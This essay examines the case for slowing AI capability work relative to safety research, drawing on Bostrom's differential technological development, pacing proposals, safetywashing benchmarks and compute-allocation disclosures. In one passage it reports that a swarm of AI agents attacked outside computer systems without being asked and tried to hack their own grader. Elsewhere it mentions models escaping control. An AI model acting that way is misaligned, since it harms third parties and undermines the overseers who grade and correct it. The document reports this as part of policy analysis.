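# Slowing AI capability investment relative to safety investment, and the case that technical safety also needs institutions

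## The two claims and the terms they use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that investing in preventing AI's risks is no longer enough and that developers must also slow the growth of what AI can do, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Also in September, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of its rival OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved the problem of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading labs had asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The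 idea goes back at least to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* that dangerous technologies be delayed and protective ones hastened.

The debate involves two claims. The first is that research on preventing irreversible harm from AI should advance faster than research that makes AI more capable, if necessary by having developers slow their capability work. The second is that technical safeguards, however good, protect people only if institutions make sure developers adopt them, then check and enforce their use. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might want capability research slowed but trust the labs with everything else, or want strict inspection of AI developers but no slowdown.

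Irreversible harm means damage from which society could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules, bodies and enforcement that binds developers, users or states. One example is a licensing agency with powers of inspection. A statement with 1,200 signatures is not an institution, though it may help to create one.

### Capability, safety and compute

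Nearly everything a frontier developer does runs on compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which need data centres and electricity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) sorts the uses of compute into three kinds, all of which compete for the same chips. The first is serving customers. The second is capability research, which mainly makes AI systems able to do more. It consists of training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to better methods. The third is safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

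Weaker models are usually less dangerous, but the words "at a given level of capability" exclude weakening or delaying models from safety research. Some work is hard to classify as either safety or capability research. For example, training models on human feedback was an alignment technique, and Pachocki credits it with making the early AI assistants possible.

Successful safety research produces technical safeguards, which are methods or devices that developers apply to an AI system to prevent harm. A safeguard can be a training method, a monitor that tracks what a model does, or a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

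### Spending more or slowing down

The claim about speed compares two rates, so developers can satisfy it by speeding up safety research or by slowing capability research. Pachocki describes the choice as whether to strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI advances or to coordinate to slow development, and prefers a combination. The two options have different results, though they are easy to confuse because both improve the position of safety research relative to capability research.

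Suppose a developer is twelve months away from a model that could do irreversible harm. Making it safe means solving 24 problems. The developer discovers these problems as capability grows, currently at a rate of two a month, and its safety team solves one a month.

| Policy | New problems a month | Solved a month | Dangerous model arrives | Problems still open then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | month 12 | 12 |
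| Double safety output | 2 | 2 | month 12 | 0 |
| Halve capability speed | 1 | 1 | month 24 | 0 |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | month 16 | 0 |
| AI doubles both speeds | 4 | 2 | month 6 | 12 |

Doubling safety output and halving capability speed both leave no safety problem open when the model arrives, but the slowdown delays the model by a year. Anyone waiting for a medicine that the model might help find has to wait a year longer. The delay also gives a legislature the eighteen months it needs to pass a law and staff an inspectorate, which it would not have if the developer had only hired more safety researchers.

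The table also assumes that safety output can double. If twice the budget produced only 40 percent more results, the team would have solved about 17 problems by month 12, leaving 7 open, whereas the slower schedule would still give it time to solve all 24. However, researchers may be able to solve some problems only by studying a stronger model, and the extra months gained by slowing down would help little with those.

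The last row separates two ways of measuring the lag. If capability research creates *c* problems a month and safety research solves *s*, the number open after *t* months is (*c* − *s*)*t*, which depends on the difference in speed. The number open when the dangerous model arrives is 24(1 − *s*/*c*), which depends only on the ratio. So when AI doubles both speeds, the number of open problems grows twice as fast, but the same number are open when the dangerous model arrives, which now happens in six months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the difference, saying that the gap between capability and control widens when capability grows faster than control does. It also cautions that slow responses alone prove nothing about the gap, since existing restrictions may already cover whatever a new model can do.

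People who call for pacing, or deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed, also disagree about how far safety must advance relative to capability. Amodei wants prevention to keep up. Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), calling on the labs to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. That would be hard to demonstrate, because real safety research does not divide into countable problems and, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a given amount of it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Comparing budgets would be simple, but budgets measure spending on research rather than the progress it produces.

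*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also models the choice, using compute in place of invented problems. In its scenario, a lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. The 75 percent figure comes from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and is not a measurement. Taking extra safety compute from customers does not change any capability date. Taking it from capability research delays those dates, but less than one might expect, because in the model halving the compute for research slows it only to about 71 percent of its original pace.

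In Gan's model, with a cap on how much service customers may lose, taking compute from customers for early safety work lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, which is still too high. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one percentage point more, so slowing down does not always add much. This result holds for that particular cap, but when customers can give up more service, the best policy in the model also takes compute from capability research.

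### Research that speeds itself up

In most industries, faster research only brings results sooner, but in AI it may also speed up later research through recursive self-improvement. Developers use AI models to build more capable models, which then speed up the next round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point. In September, Amodei used the term more loosely for AI's growing share in building the next generation, and said that this was starting to happen across the industry. The argument about speed requires only the looser sense, because development can accelerate even if people are still involved.

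There is evidence that AI has started to automate parts of AI development. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These are narrow measures, and Anthropic says that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that AI agents at OpenAI now do three days of work for every day that a human researcher does.

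A simple calculation shows why this makes speed a separate question. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to build, and each generation makes research 50% faster. The next generation takes eight months, the one after that a little over five, and the one after that about three and a half. A six-month safety test fits within the first two intervals but none of the later ones, even with no cut to the testing budget. If nothing else slowed the work, all the generations together would take no more than three years, however many there were.

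Something usually slows progress. Compute may run short, and Anthropic found that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. But a developer in a hurry has reason to cut that review.

Safety research can also accelerate. In one Anthropic experiment, teams tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, and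 AI systems improve fastest at what someone can score. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if new models replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work.

### No second attempt

Flying became safe partly through crashes. Investigators examined the wreckage and found the cause, and regulators made other operators fix the same fault. Engineers learned much of what they know about safety this way, and the method still works for most harms from AI, though only after people have been hurt. If safety research lags behind capabilities and a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, some users suffer before the developer corrects the model.

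Bostrom argues that nobody can manage extinction and comparable disasters by trial and error, because the first error leaves no chance to try again. The same is true of a permanent loss of control, even if everyone survives it, since people might understand what went wrong and have no power to fix it. Safeguards against such disasters are useful only if they are in place beforehand, whereas those introduced after a recoverable accident can still help prevent another.

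A record without catastrophe isn't much reassurance either. If each new generation of models carried a 5 percent chance of irreversible catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten generations unharmed would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Disaster would more likely than not be avoided, and people looking back could easily conclude that the danger had been imaginary.

Smaller failures may come first, though, and society can learn from those. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was slight. Bores and colleagues called such incidents a warning shot. How far warnings can replace trial and error depends on whether fixes to today's models still work in stronger ones, and Pachocki gives reasons to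 doubt that they will. Models face situations increasingly unlike their training, and the agents in this incident followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had been taught.

Not every large harm is irreversible, either. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but economies have recovered from worse. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher puts the chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, and says that it would be "hard for humanity to recover". A hard recovery may still be possible, so the argument from irreversibility is strongest for extinction and weakens as recovery becomes easier to imagine.

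### What "not sufficient" means

A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result by itself, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. The claim about institutions is that technical safeguards are not sufficient for safety. For example, suppose a monitor catches every attempt by a model to escape its developer's control. If one company uses the monitor but another switches it off because it slows the product down, the public is still exposed to the second company's model, even though the monitor works as designed.

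Technical safeguards are still necessary, because laws can't do the job alone. A statute can require a developer to keep control of its models without providing a method for doing so, and an inspector can't check compliance without a reliable test. Pachocki's proposal needs both widely mandated safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce, and research good enough to tell whether a model meets them.

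The claim is also stronger than saying that institutions help. Almost anyone would grant that, including someone who thinks good safeguards would spread without them. Some do spread that way. Developers adopted training on human feedback because it made better products, without any law requiring it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits, customers and the press reward careful companies until others copy them. If that pressure were reliable, the market could provide the help that safeguards need. The case for institutions therefore rests on safeguards that slow a company down or cost it money while mostly protecting other people. Amodei does not rely on the market alone. He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and he goes on to outline legislation.

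Fewer kinds of institution can guard against irreversible harm. Courts and liability law act mainly after the damage, and they rely on there being someone to compensate and a company to sue. Preventing extinction or a permanent loss of control requires checking AI systems before release, and sometimes before training finishes, when most of the evidence is still inside the developer. This is why Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work within the companies, with the same kind of access as employees.

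## Bostrom's argument for changing the order in which technologies arrive

The claim that safety research should outpace capability research applies a more general principle that Bostrom named differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A few paragraphs near the end of the 2002 paper present it as a fallback for when bans fail. Bostrom thought nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least while many governments act independently and the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some things, such as chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but it would be no use against tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, where one breach could kill everyone. People can still influence how fast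 each technology develops, though, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-copying machines to exist before many countries could build the machines.

Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that once it existed it could help with other dangers, especially those from nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI. By 2024 the reverse was true, and Nielsen wonders how much the list of protective technologies simply reflects what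 people fear at the time.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, kept the principle and largely reversed the advice on AI. Chapter 14 of the book also contains a fuller argument for the principle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible.
2. They can still change when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then.
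3. Some orders of arrival are safer than others.
4. Funders and governments can tell which orders are safer, at least well enough to act on.
5. They should therefore use money and policy to delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones.

Bostrom does not state the premise about what funders can tell, but the conclusion needs it, and it is the weakest of the four.

### Will people build everything anyway?

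Bostrom's argument starts from the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The person pouring decides where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if the pouring goes on long enough. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* makes a stronger claim, since it leaves out the words "important basic" and extends the conjecture to everything the laws of physics allow. Under Bostrom's version, a particular weapon might never exist, as long as someone obtains the underlying capability.

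Bostrom's argument depends little on the conjecture that all important technologies will eventually be developed if research continues. His image of a box illustrates the conjecture but isn't evidence for it. He grants the conjecture to people who call steering technology pointless, to show that they would be wrong even if it were true. If it is false, and some dangerous technologies might never arrive, the case for delaying them is stronger.

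Nielsen thinks the 2002 paper dismissed bans too quickly. Most people lock their doors even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never won a general ban, but they plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody did. Nielsen leaves open whether that was good for humanity, but it suggests that public feeling can destroy a technology's commercial potential. The comparison with locks is less reassuring when a single break-in is fatal. An imperfect ban then only delays the technology, though delay is what Bostrom wanted.

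### Changing the order

Bostrom argues that even if someone will eventually develop a technology, it still matters when, by whom and with what defences available, and that funding can affect all three. He is answering researchers who, when a government proposes to cut their field because of its dangers, tend to say that somebody else will do the work anyway. He points out that they rarely say this when a government offers them more money, although it would apply equally well. Self-interest may explain the difference, but a fairly altruistic person could sincerely reason the same way. If a technology brings its inventors a small benefit and does everyone else a larger harm, anyone convinced that a rival will develop it regardless may as well take the benefit.

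The history of refrigerators shows how one policy can slow a harmful technology and speed up a protective one. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs. Nielsen counts this as the market working well, since buyers had an obvious reason to want a refrigerator that couldn't poison them. But CFCs damage the ozone layer, which buyers wouldn't notice. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, which gave chemical companies that were about to lose a market good reason to speed up work on their substitutes. It helped that scientists had already measured the damage and that the ozone layer could recover. Neither would be true of an irreversible catastrophe, so the example shows that the method can work, but not that governments would use it in time.

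Trying to change the order in which technologies arrive can also backfire when developing one technology tends to lead to another, a link Bostrom calls a technology coupling. His example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software closely enough that the copy thinks as the original did. Even if emulation would be safer than AI designed from scratch, a funder who backs it will pay for a lot of neuroscience. Engineers might use that neuroscience to build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods but lacks human motives, before anyone can copy a whole brain. Bostrom suspects that such AI would be less safe than AI designed from scratch, so the funder might aim for the safest of the three and bring about the least safe.

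Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) records Bostrom's worry that funding a narrow, protective part of bioengineering might lead other funders to shift their money to riskier work in related areas. If a foundation gives $10 million to protective research and other funders respond by moving $6 million from it to riskier work, protective research gains only $4 million, while the riskier work gains $6 million.

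### Which order is safer?

The safest order sometimes puts the more dangerous technology first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advanced nanotechnology carries a 10 percent chance of irreversible catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28 percent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, Bostrom expects it to deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, so the total stays near 20 percent.

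That result assumes that superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom admits in an endnote that a lesser danger might force governments to cooperate and leave them better prepared for AI. If surviving nanotechnology cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 percent to below about 11 percent, nanotechnology should come first. Nielsen questions whether superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer, because it would do the opposite if it helped attackers more than defenders. The two technologies may also arrive close together. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that could stand in for human researchers would probably make technology in general advance very fast.

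With some technologies, it is hard to say what would count as protective. Nielsen recalls that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed 1980s shield against long-range missiles would make a nuclear first strike more likely, even though it sounds purely defensive. If the enemy has 1,000 missiles and the shield can stop 90, it is nearly useless against an all-out attack. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop 90 of the remaining 100. The shield is therefore most useful to an owner who strikes first, and an opponent who fears this might attack before that happens.

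Nielsen has similar doubts about devices that connect brains to computers, which some well-informed people call obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building material, are much easier to judge, but the principle is supposed to guide investment in new ones. Nielsen is unsure whether the category is defined well enough to be useful, and recommends that several independent groups judge each line of work and keep reconsidering their judgments.

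Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, avoid some of this difficulty by focusing on a specific risk. A missile shield might reduce the danger from an accidental launch and increase the danger of a deliberate war, and a government can weigh those effects without deciding whether the shield is protective overall. They propose delaying or halting risky technologies and favouring safety, defensive and substitute technologies. For a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, better containment would be a safety technology, a vaccine for the people outside would be defensive, and a way to do the same research without live virus would be a substitute. In AI, a developer could align a general model better, a software company could harden its products against AI-run attacks, and a hospital could use a narrow diagnostic model without dangerous abilities.

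### What Bostrom says about slowing AI

In 2014 Bostrom gave two reasons to expect superintelligence to be less dangerous the later it comes. Researchers would have longer to work out how to control it, and humanity might become more cooperative and sensible in the meantime. Waiting a decade seemed fairly safe, because the dangers that build up year by year (state risks) looked low compared with the danger of the transition itself (a step risk). Bostrom concluded that hastening AI was probably bad if future people count equally with the living, though this could change if other threats to humanity's survival were very high.

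Kenzi Amodei suspects that delaying superintelligence is riskier than Bostrom assumed, and *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, sets out the reasoning. Astronomers see a vast number of stars and no sign of alien civilisations, so something may usually stop civilisations before they spread through space. Runaway AI probably isn't the obstacle, because it would itself spread visibly. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, it is more likely some other danger that comes before superintelligence, which would make delay riskier. But the obstacle may lie in the past. If life hardly ever begins, the absence of visible civilisations is no evidence about the dangers of the next decade.

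The book also discusses hardware overhang, which has since become a common argument against pausing AI. An overhang exists when computers are already much more powerful than the first successful program needs. Once that program exists, it can improve quickly, leaving people little time to react. Suppose researchers hold the program back for six years while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. The same budget would then pay for eight times as many copies on the first day.

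Bostrom used the idea of a hardware overhang as one reason why faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. The argument against pausing uses it to warn about delaying software instead. One of the book's endnotes comes close to this argument, saying that bringing brain emulation forward could reduce both the overhang and the time to prepare. A pause creates this danger only if chips keep improving or accumulating while software waits. Slowing both would avoid it, although Bostrom doubted that anyone had much influence over the pace of hardware. There is also less unused computing capacity than there would be if a lone programmer had a sudden insight, because frontier developers already train their models on enormous amounts of compute. Still, the chips now serving customers could quickly be switched to running a new model.

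People alive now have a more personal reason to hurry. Almost all of them will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well could probably extend their lives enormously. In another endnote, Bostrom supposes that 1 percent of people die each year and that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction. If everyone waits a year, 99 percent are still alive when superintelligence arrives, and on average 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79 percent, survive. Developing it immediately would save as many people even if the risk were almost 21 percent. So for people alive now, taken together, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

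The same endnote describes an odd result in which voters keep delaying superintelligence until they have all died, though each wanted it to arrive eventually. Most deaths fall on the old and the sick, so a healthy thirty-year-old has much less than a 1 percent chance of dying this year and would gladly wait a year to make superintelligence one percentage point safer. So would most voters, and if every year offered the same trade-off, they would vote to wait every time. *Superintelligence 27* adds that people have less reason to hurry once they have a fair chance of a very long life by other means, because they would then lose more in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper.

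Another objection to going slowly is that people don't prepare for dangers they don't believe in. Bostrom takes this argument from Eric Drexler, who made it about nanotechnology, and restates it for any dangerous technology X. According to the argument, reducing the risks of X requires a period of serious preparation, which will begin only when society takes X seriously, and society will do that only when a large research effort is under way. An earlier effort takes longer to succeed, because the supporting technologies are less advanced, and so leaves more years to prepare. Research on X should therefore start at once. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, puts superintelligence in place of X. Bostrom presents the argument without endorsing it, as an example of trying to get a sensible response from people by playing on their biases, and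 worries that such tactics make it harder for anyone to trust what others say. The argument has lost most of its force for AI, because a large research effort is already well under way and it is too late to start early.

*Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) interpreted Bostrom's book as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only government-approved researchers allowed to work on it. Bostrom imagined an international project under extreme security, with its scientists possibly cut off from the outside world. For the time being, though, he suggested only a moral norm that superintelligence should benefit all humanity. In chapter 15 he also warned researchers against working on technical problems whose solution would speed up AI more than it would advance methods of control.

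Bostrom set no ratio of safety spending to capability spending when discussing the principle in 2002 and 2014. The closest is a remark in notes that Open Philanthropy published. Bostrom thought that if 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, the net effect on existential risk would be good, even if faster AI development were bad in itself, because safety was by far the smaller field. If safety had 50 people and development had 10,000, the newcomers would triple safety research and add 1 percent to development. If both fields had 5,000 people, each would grow by 2 percent and the argument would fail. Bostrom was addressing where extra people do the most good at a given moment, and did not propose what share of a budget safety should have.

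### Ideas, markets and public money

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to knowledge in general and called it differential intellectual progress. For AI, they wanted progress on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety to outpace progress on capability, so that people could build safe superhuman AI before they could build the unsafe kind. The labs are now debating nearly the same claim about speed. Brian Tomasik broadened the idea to include social science, philosophy and international cooperation, and argued that people with quite different values could all gain from putting wisdom ahead of technology.

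Bostrom observes that if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. But he expected greater intelligence to help more with controlling AI than with building it, because control seemed to need foresight and theory, while building AI needed a lot of trial and error. That looks less certain now, because much safety research has also become experimental, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that capability research may be easier to speed up. If so, AI research assistants will widen the gap between capability and safety unless someone deliberately puts more of them to work on safety.

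Nielsen finds that markets supply protective technology well when customers bear the danger and can easily see it. For example, the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered from its early crashes. Markets do badly when the danger falls on other people, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. A customer can see when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but not that its successor is slightly more likely to escape human control.

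Economists often recommend taxing such harms, and Nielsen considers a general tax on danger. But a government would have to estimate the cost of a harm that has never happened and that no company could pay for if it did. Governments could also pay for protection directly. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, calls for public investment because too few projects use AI to build things that help defenders more than attackers. This would speed up protective technology without restricting other work, so it would avoid most of the dispute over bans, but it would not slow capability research.

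Governments have slowed technology before. Nielsen suggests that the rise of safety regulation may partly explain why economic growth has been slower since about 1970, although economists disagree about the cause. If that is right, institutions can change the pace of technology on a very large scale. But a medicine that would protect people has to wait for approval just as a harmful one does, and differential development requires institutions to delay harmful technologies more than protective ones.

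Nielsen therefore sees the alignment problem as larger than getting one AI system to behave, since an enemy may build another, and small teams can often outdo frontier systems a few years later. Nielsen restates the problem as getting a liberal society to strongly prioritize protective technology while keeping its liberal values. This would include alignment research and slowing or pausing the capability work that undermines it.

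## Telling safety research from capability research

Anyone who wants to prioritize safety research over capability research has to decide which projects are which. A project's name is a poor guide, because researchers may expect their work to make AI safer when its main effect is to make AI more capable in general, and their employer gets good publicity from calling it safety research in either case.

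### Safety relative to capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed counting work as safety progress only if it improves safety relative to AI systems' general capabilities. They worried that naive attempts to make AI safer could backfire by making it more powerful.

Their measure of reliability helps show why the balance matters. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines" of reliability, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 100 tasks, and new training cuts that to 1 in 1,000, adding a nine. If customers keep giving it 1,000 tasks a day, dangerous mistakes fall from ten a day to one. But if the same training makes the model so useful that customers give it 10,000 tasks a day, there are still ten dangerous mistakes a day. They may also be worse, because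 people now trust the model with more important work.

Some research clearly improves safety more than capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's recurring example is anomaly detection, which means building tools to identify unusual behavior in a system. These tools alert operators to trouble but do little to make the model better at its job. For most other work, nobody can calculate the ratio of safety gained to capability gained, because the two have no common unit.

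Unimportant work can also have a good ratio. Imagine one project that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and adds no capability, and another that lowers it by two percentage points but brings the next model forward by a week. The first has the better ratio, but most people would prefer the second. The ratio is useful for spotting capability research labelled as safety, but a funder who ranked projects by it would support a lot of harmless but unimportant work.

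### Safety scores that rise with capability

Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and other researchers tried to replace intuition with measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, to find out whether those presented as safety tests mostly measure general capability.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models, including versions of Llama and Mixtral, on twelve capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the rest. The researchers used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability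 score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

This measure, called Spearman's correlation, is 100 percent for identical rankings and about zero for unrelated ones. For example, the safety and capability rankings of five models might match except that first and second place are swapped, as are fourth and fifth. Four models are then each out by one place, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 80 percent.

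Two benchmarks for alignment with human preferences came out nearly that high or not far below:

| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote between the answers of two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically tracks another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low. When an alignment benchmark correlates this strongly with capability, a developer could train a larger model, see its alignment score rise and announce progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

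A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is unrelated to safety. More capable models are less likely to cause random accidents, as Ren and colleagues point out, though these models can do more harm if people misuse them. Scores on a test of accidents might therefore rise with capability and still measure a worthwhile improvement, though one that developers were going to deliver anyway. The companies with the most compute may also do the most safety work, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of compute from those of safety work. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test of how often a model uses semicolons would probably have one too.

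Ren and colleagues want safety research to take models beyond the standard path of development. As a hypothetical example, if models have been gaining 6 points on a safety benchmark for every 10 points of capability, a technique that adds 5 points of capability and 3 of safety only moves a model along the trend. A technique that adds 5 points of capability and 8 of safety puts the model 5 points above the trend. The researchers found it hard to predict by argument which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and recommended that designers of safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capability.

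The models in the study are now old, and the exact percentages may not hold for agents that work alone for hours, but the underlying difficulty remains. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) still consider the boundary too fuzzy for any classification to reliably predict whether an activity will improve capability.

### Training on human feedback

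Most of the difficulty in telling safety research from capability research comes from dual-effect research, which improves both safety and capability. The best-known example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those chosen. People tend to prefer answers that are correct and answers that don't help anyone make a poison, so a model trained on their choices is likely to become both more useful and safer.

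Ren and colleagues give arguments for and against counting training on human preferences as safety research, partly to show how little such arguments settle. Supporters can say that it affects a model's goals rather than its abilities. Those abilities may carry over into unfamiliar situations when the goals do not, so someone has to work on the goals. The opposing argument is that people like clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy them means training it to be cleverer. Much of what developers call human preference also concerns business tasks, such as summarising a document or completing code.

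The benchmark results partly support the sceptics. Some of the best base models, which had not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Raw capability could evidently make up for the missing training. But MT-Bench grades conversation, and a model could score well on it and still help someone make a poison, so the result is strong evidence about the benchmark but weaker evidence about the technique.

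The result of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test depends on how far one follows the consequences. Suppose feedback training cuts the chance that a given model causes a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5. On that evidence, it passes easily. But suppose it also makes the model pleasant enough to sell, and the revenue brings the next, more dangerous model a year earlier. In that case, whether the training makes the world safer depends on what safety researchers would have done with the lost year, which no test of the first model can show.

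*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by defining safety progress as the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Feedback training qualifies if it makes the next model safer to build, even if that model also arrives sooner as a result. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats the ability to hold development back as a separate matter. This is a reasonable way to think about what the world needs, but it is less help to a regulator who has to classify a training run as either safety or capability research.

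In current practice, the same stage of training often improves both safety and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model learns from examples about refusing dangerous requests as well as examples about mathematics. A developer might be able to separate the two, but a record of chip use might show only one long job.

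The overlap also affects how early a regulator can commit to a budget. Gan tested simple rules that hold each use of compute at a constant share. Under these rules, fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm unless safety work also advances capability. If it does, a large safety budget may speed up development of the models it is meant to guard against.

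### Counting the compute

Regulators could count the compute that goes into each project instead of trying to measure the project's effects. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Chips are physical objects that draw power, so they are easier to track than researchers' ideas.

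In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company uses its compute, checked by independent auditors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs them, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the procedure in four steps.

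The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. Depending on the kind of work, it also records the model, the code or data, and a transcript, unless the company has promised a customer not to keep one. If an AI agent launches a research job, the log links the job to the agent. The log also marks customer conversations that are later used in training.

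Next the company adds up the hours and classifies the jobs, using a mixture of AI and human judgment. Chips differ in power, so it has to convert their hours to a common unit. If capability research runs on 100 new chips and safety research on 100 old ones, and a new chip does three times as much work as an old one, capability research gets 75 percent of the compute with half the chips. The company also estimates how much of its compute sits idle, for example because it is holding chips in reserve or has not yet started using them.

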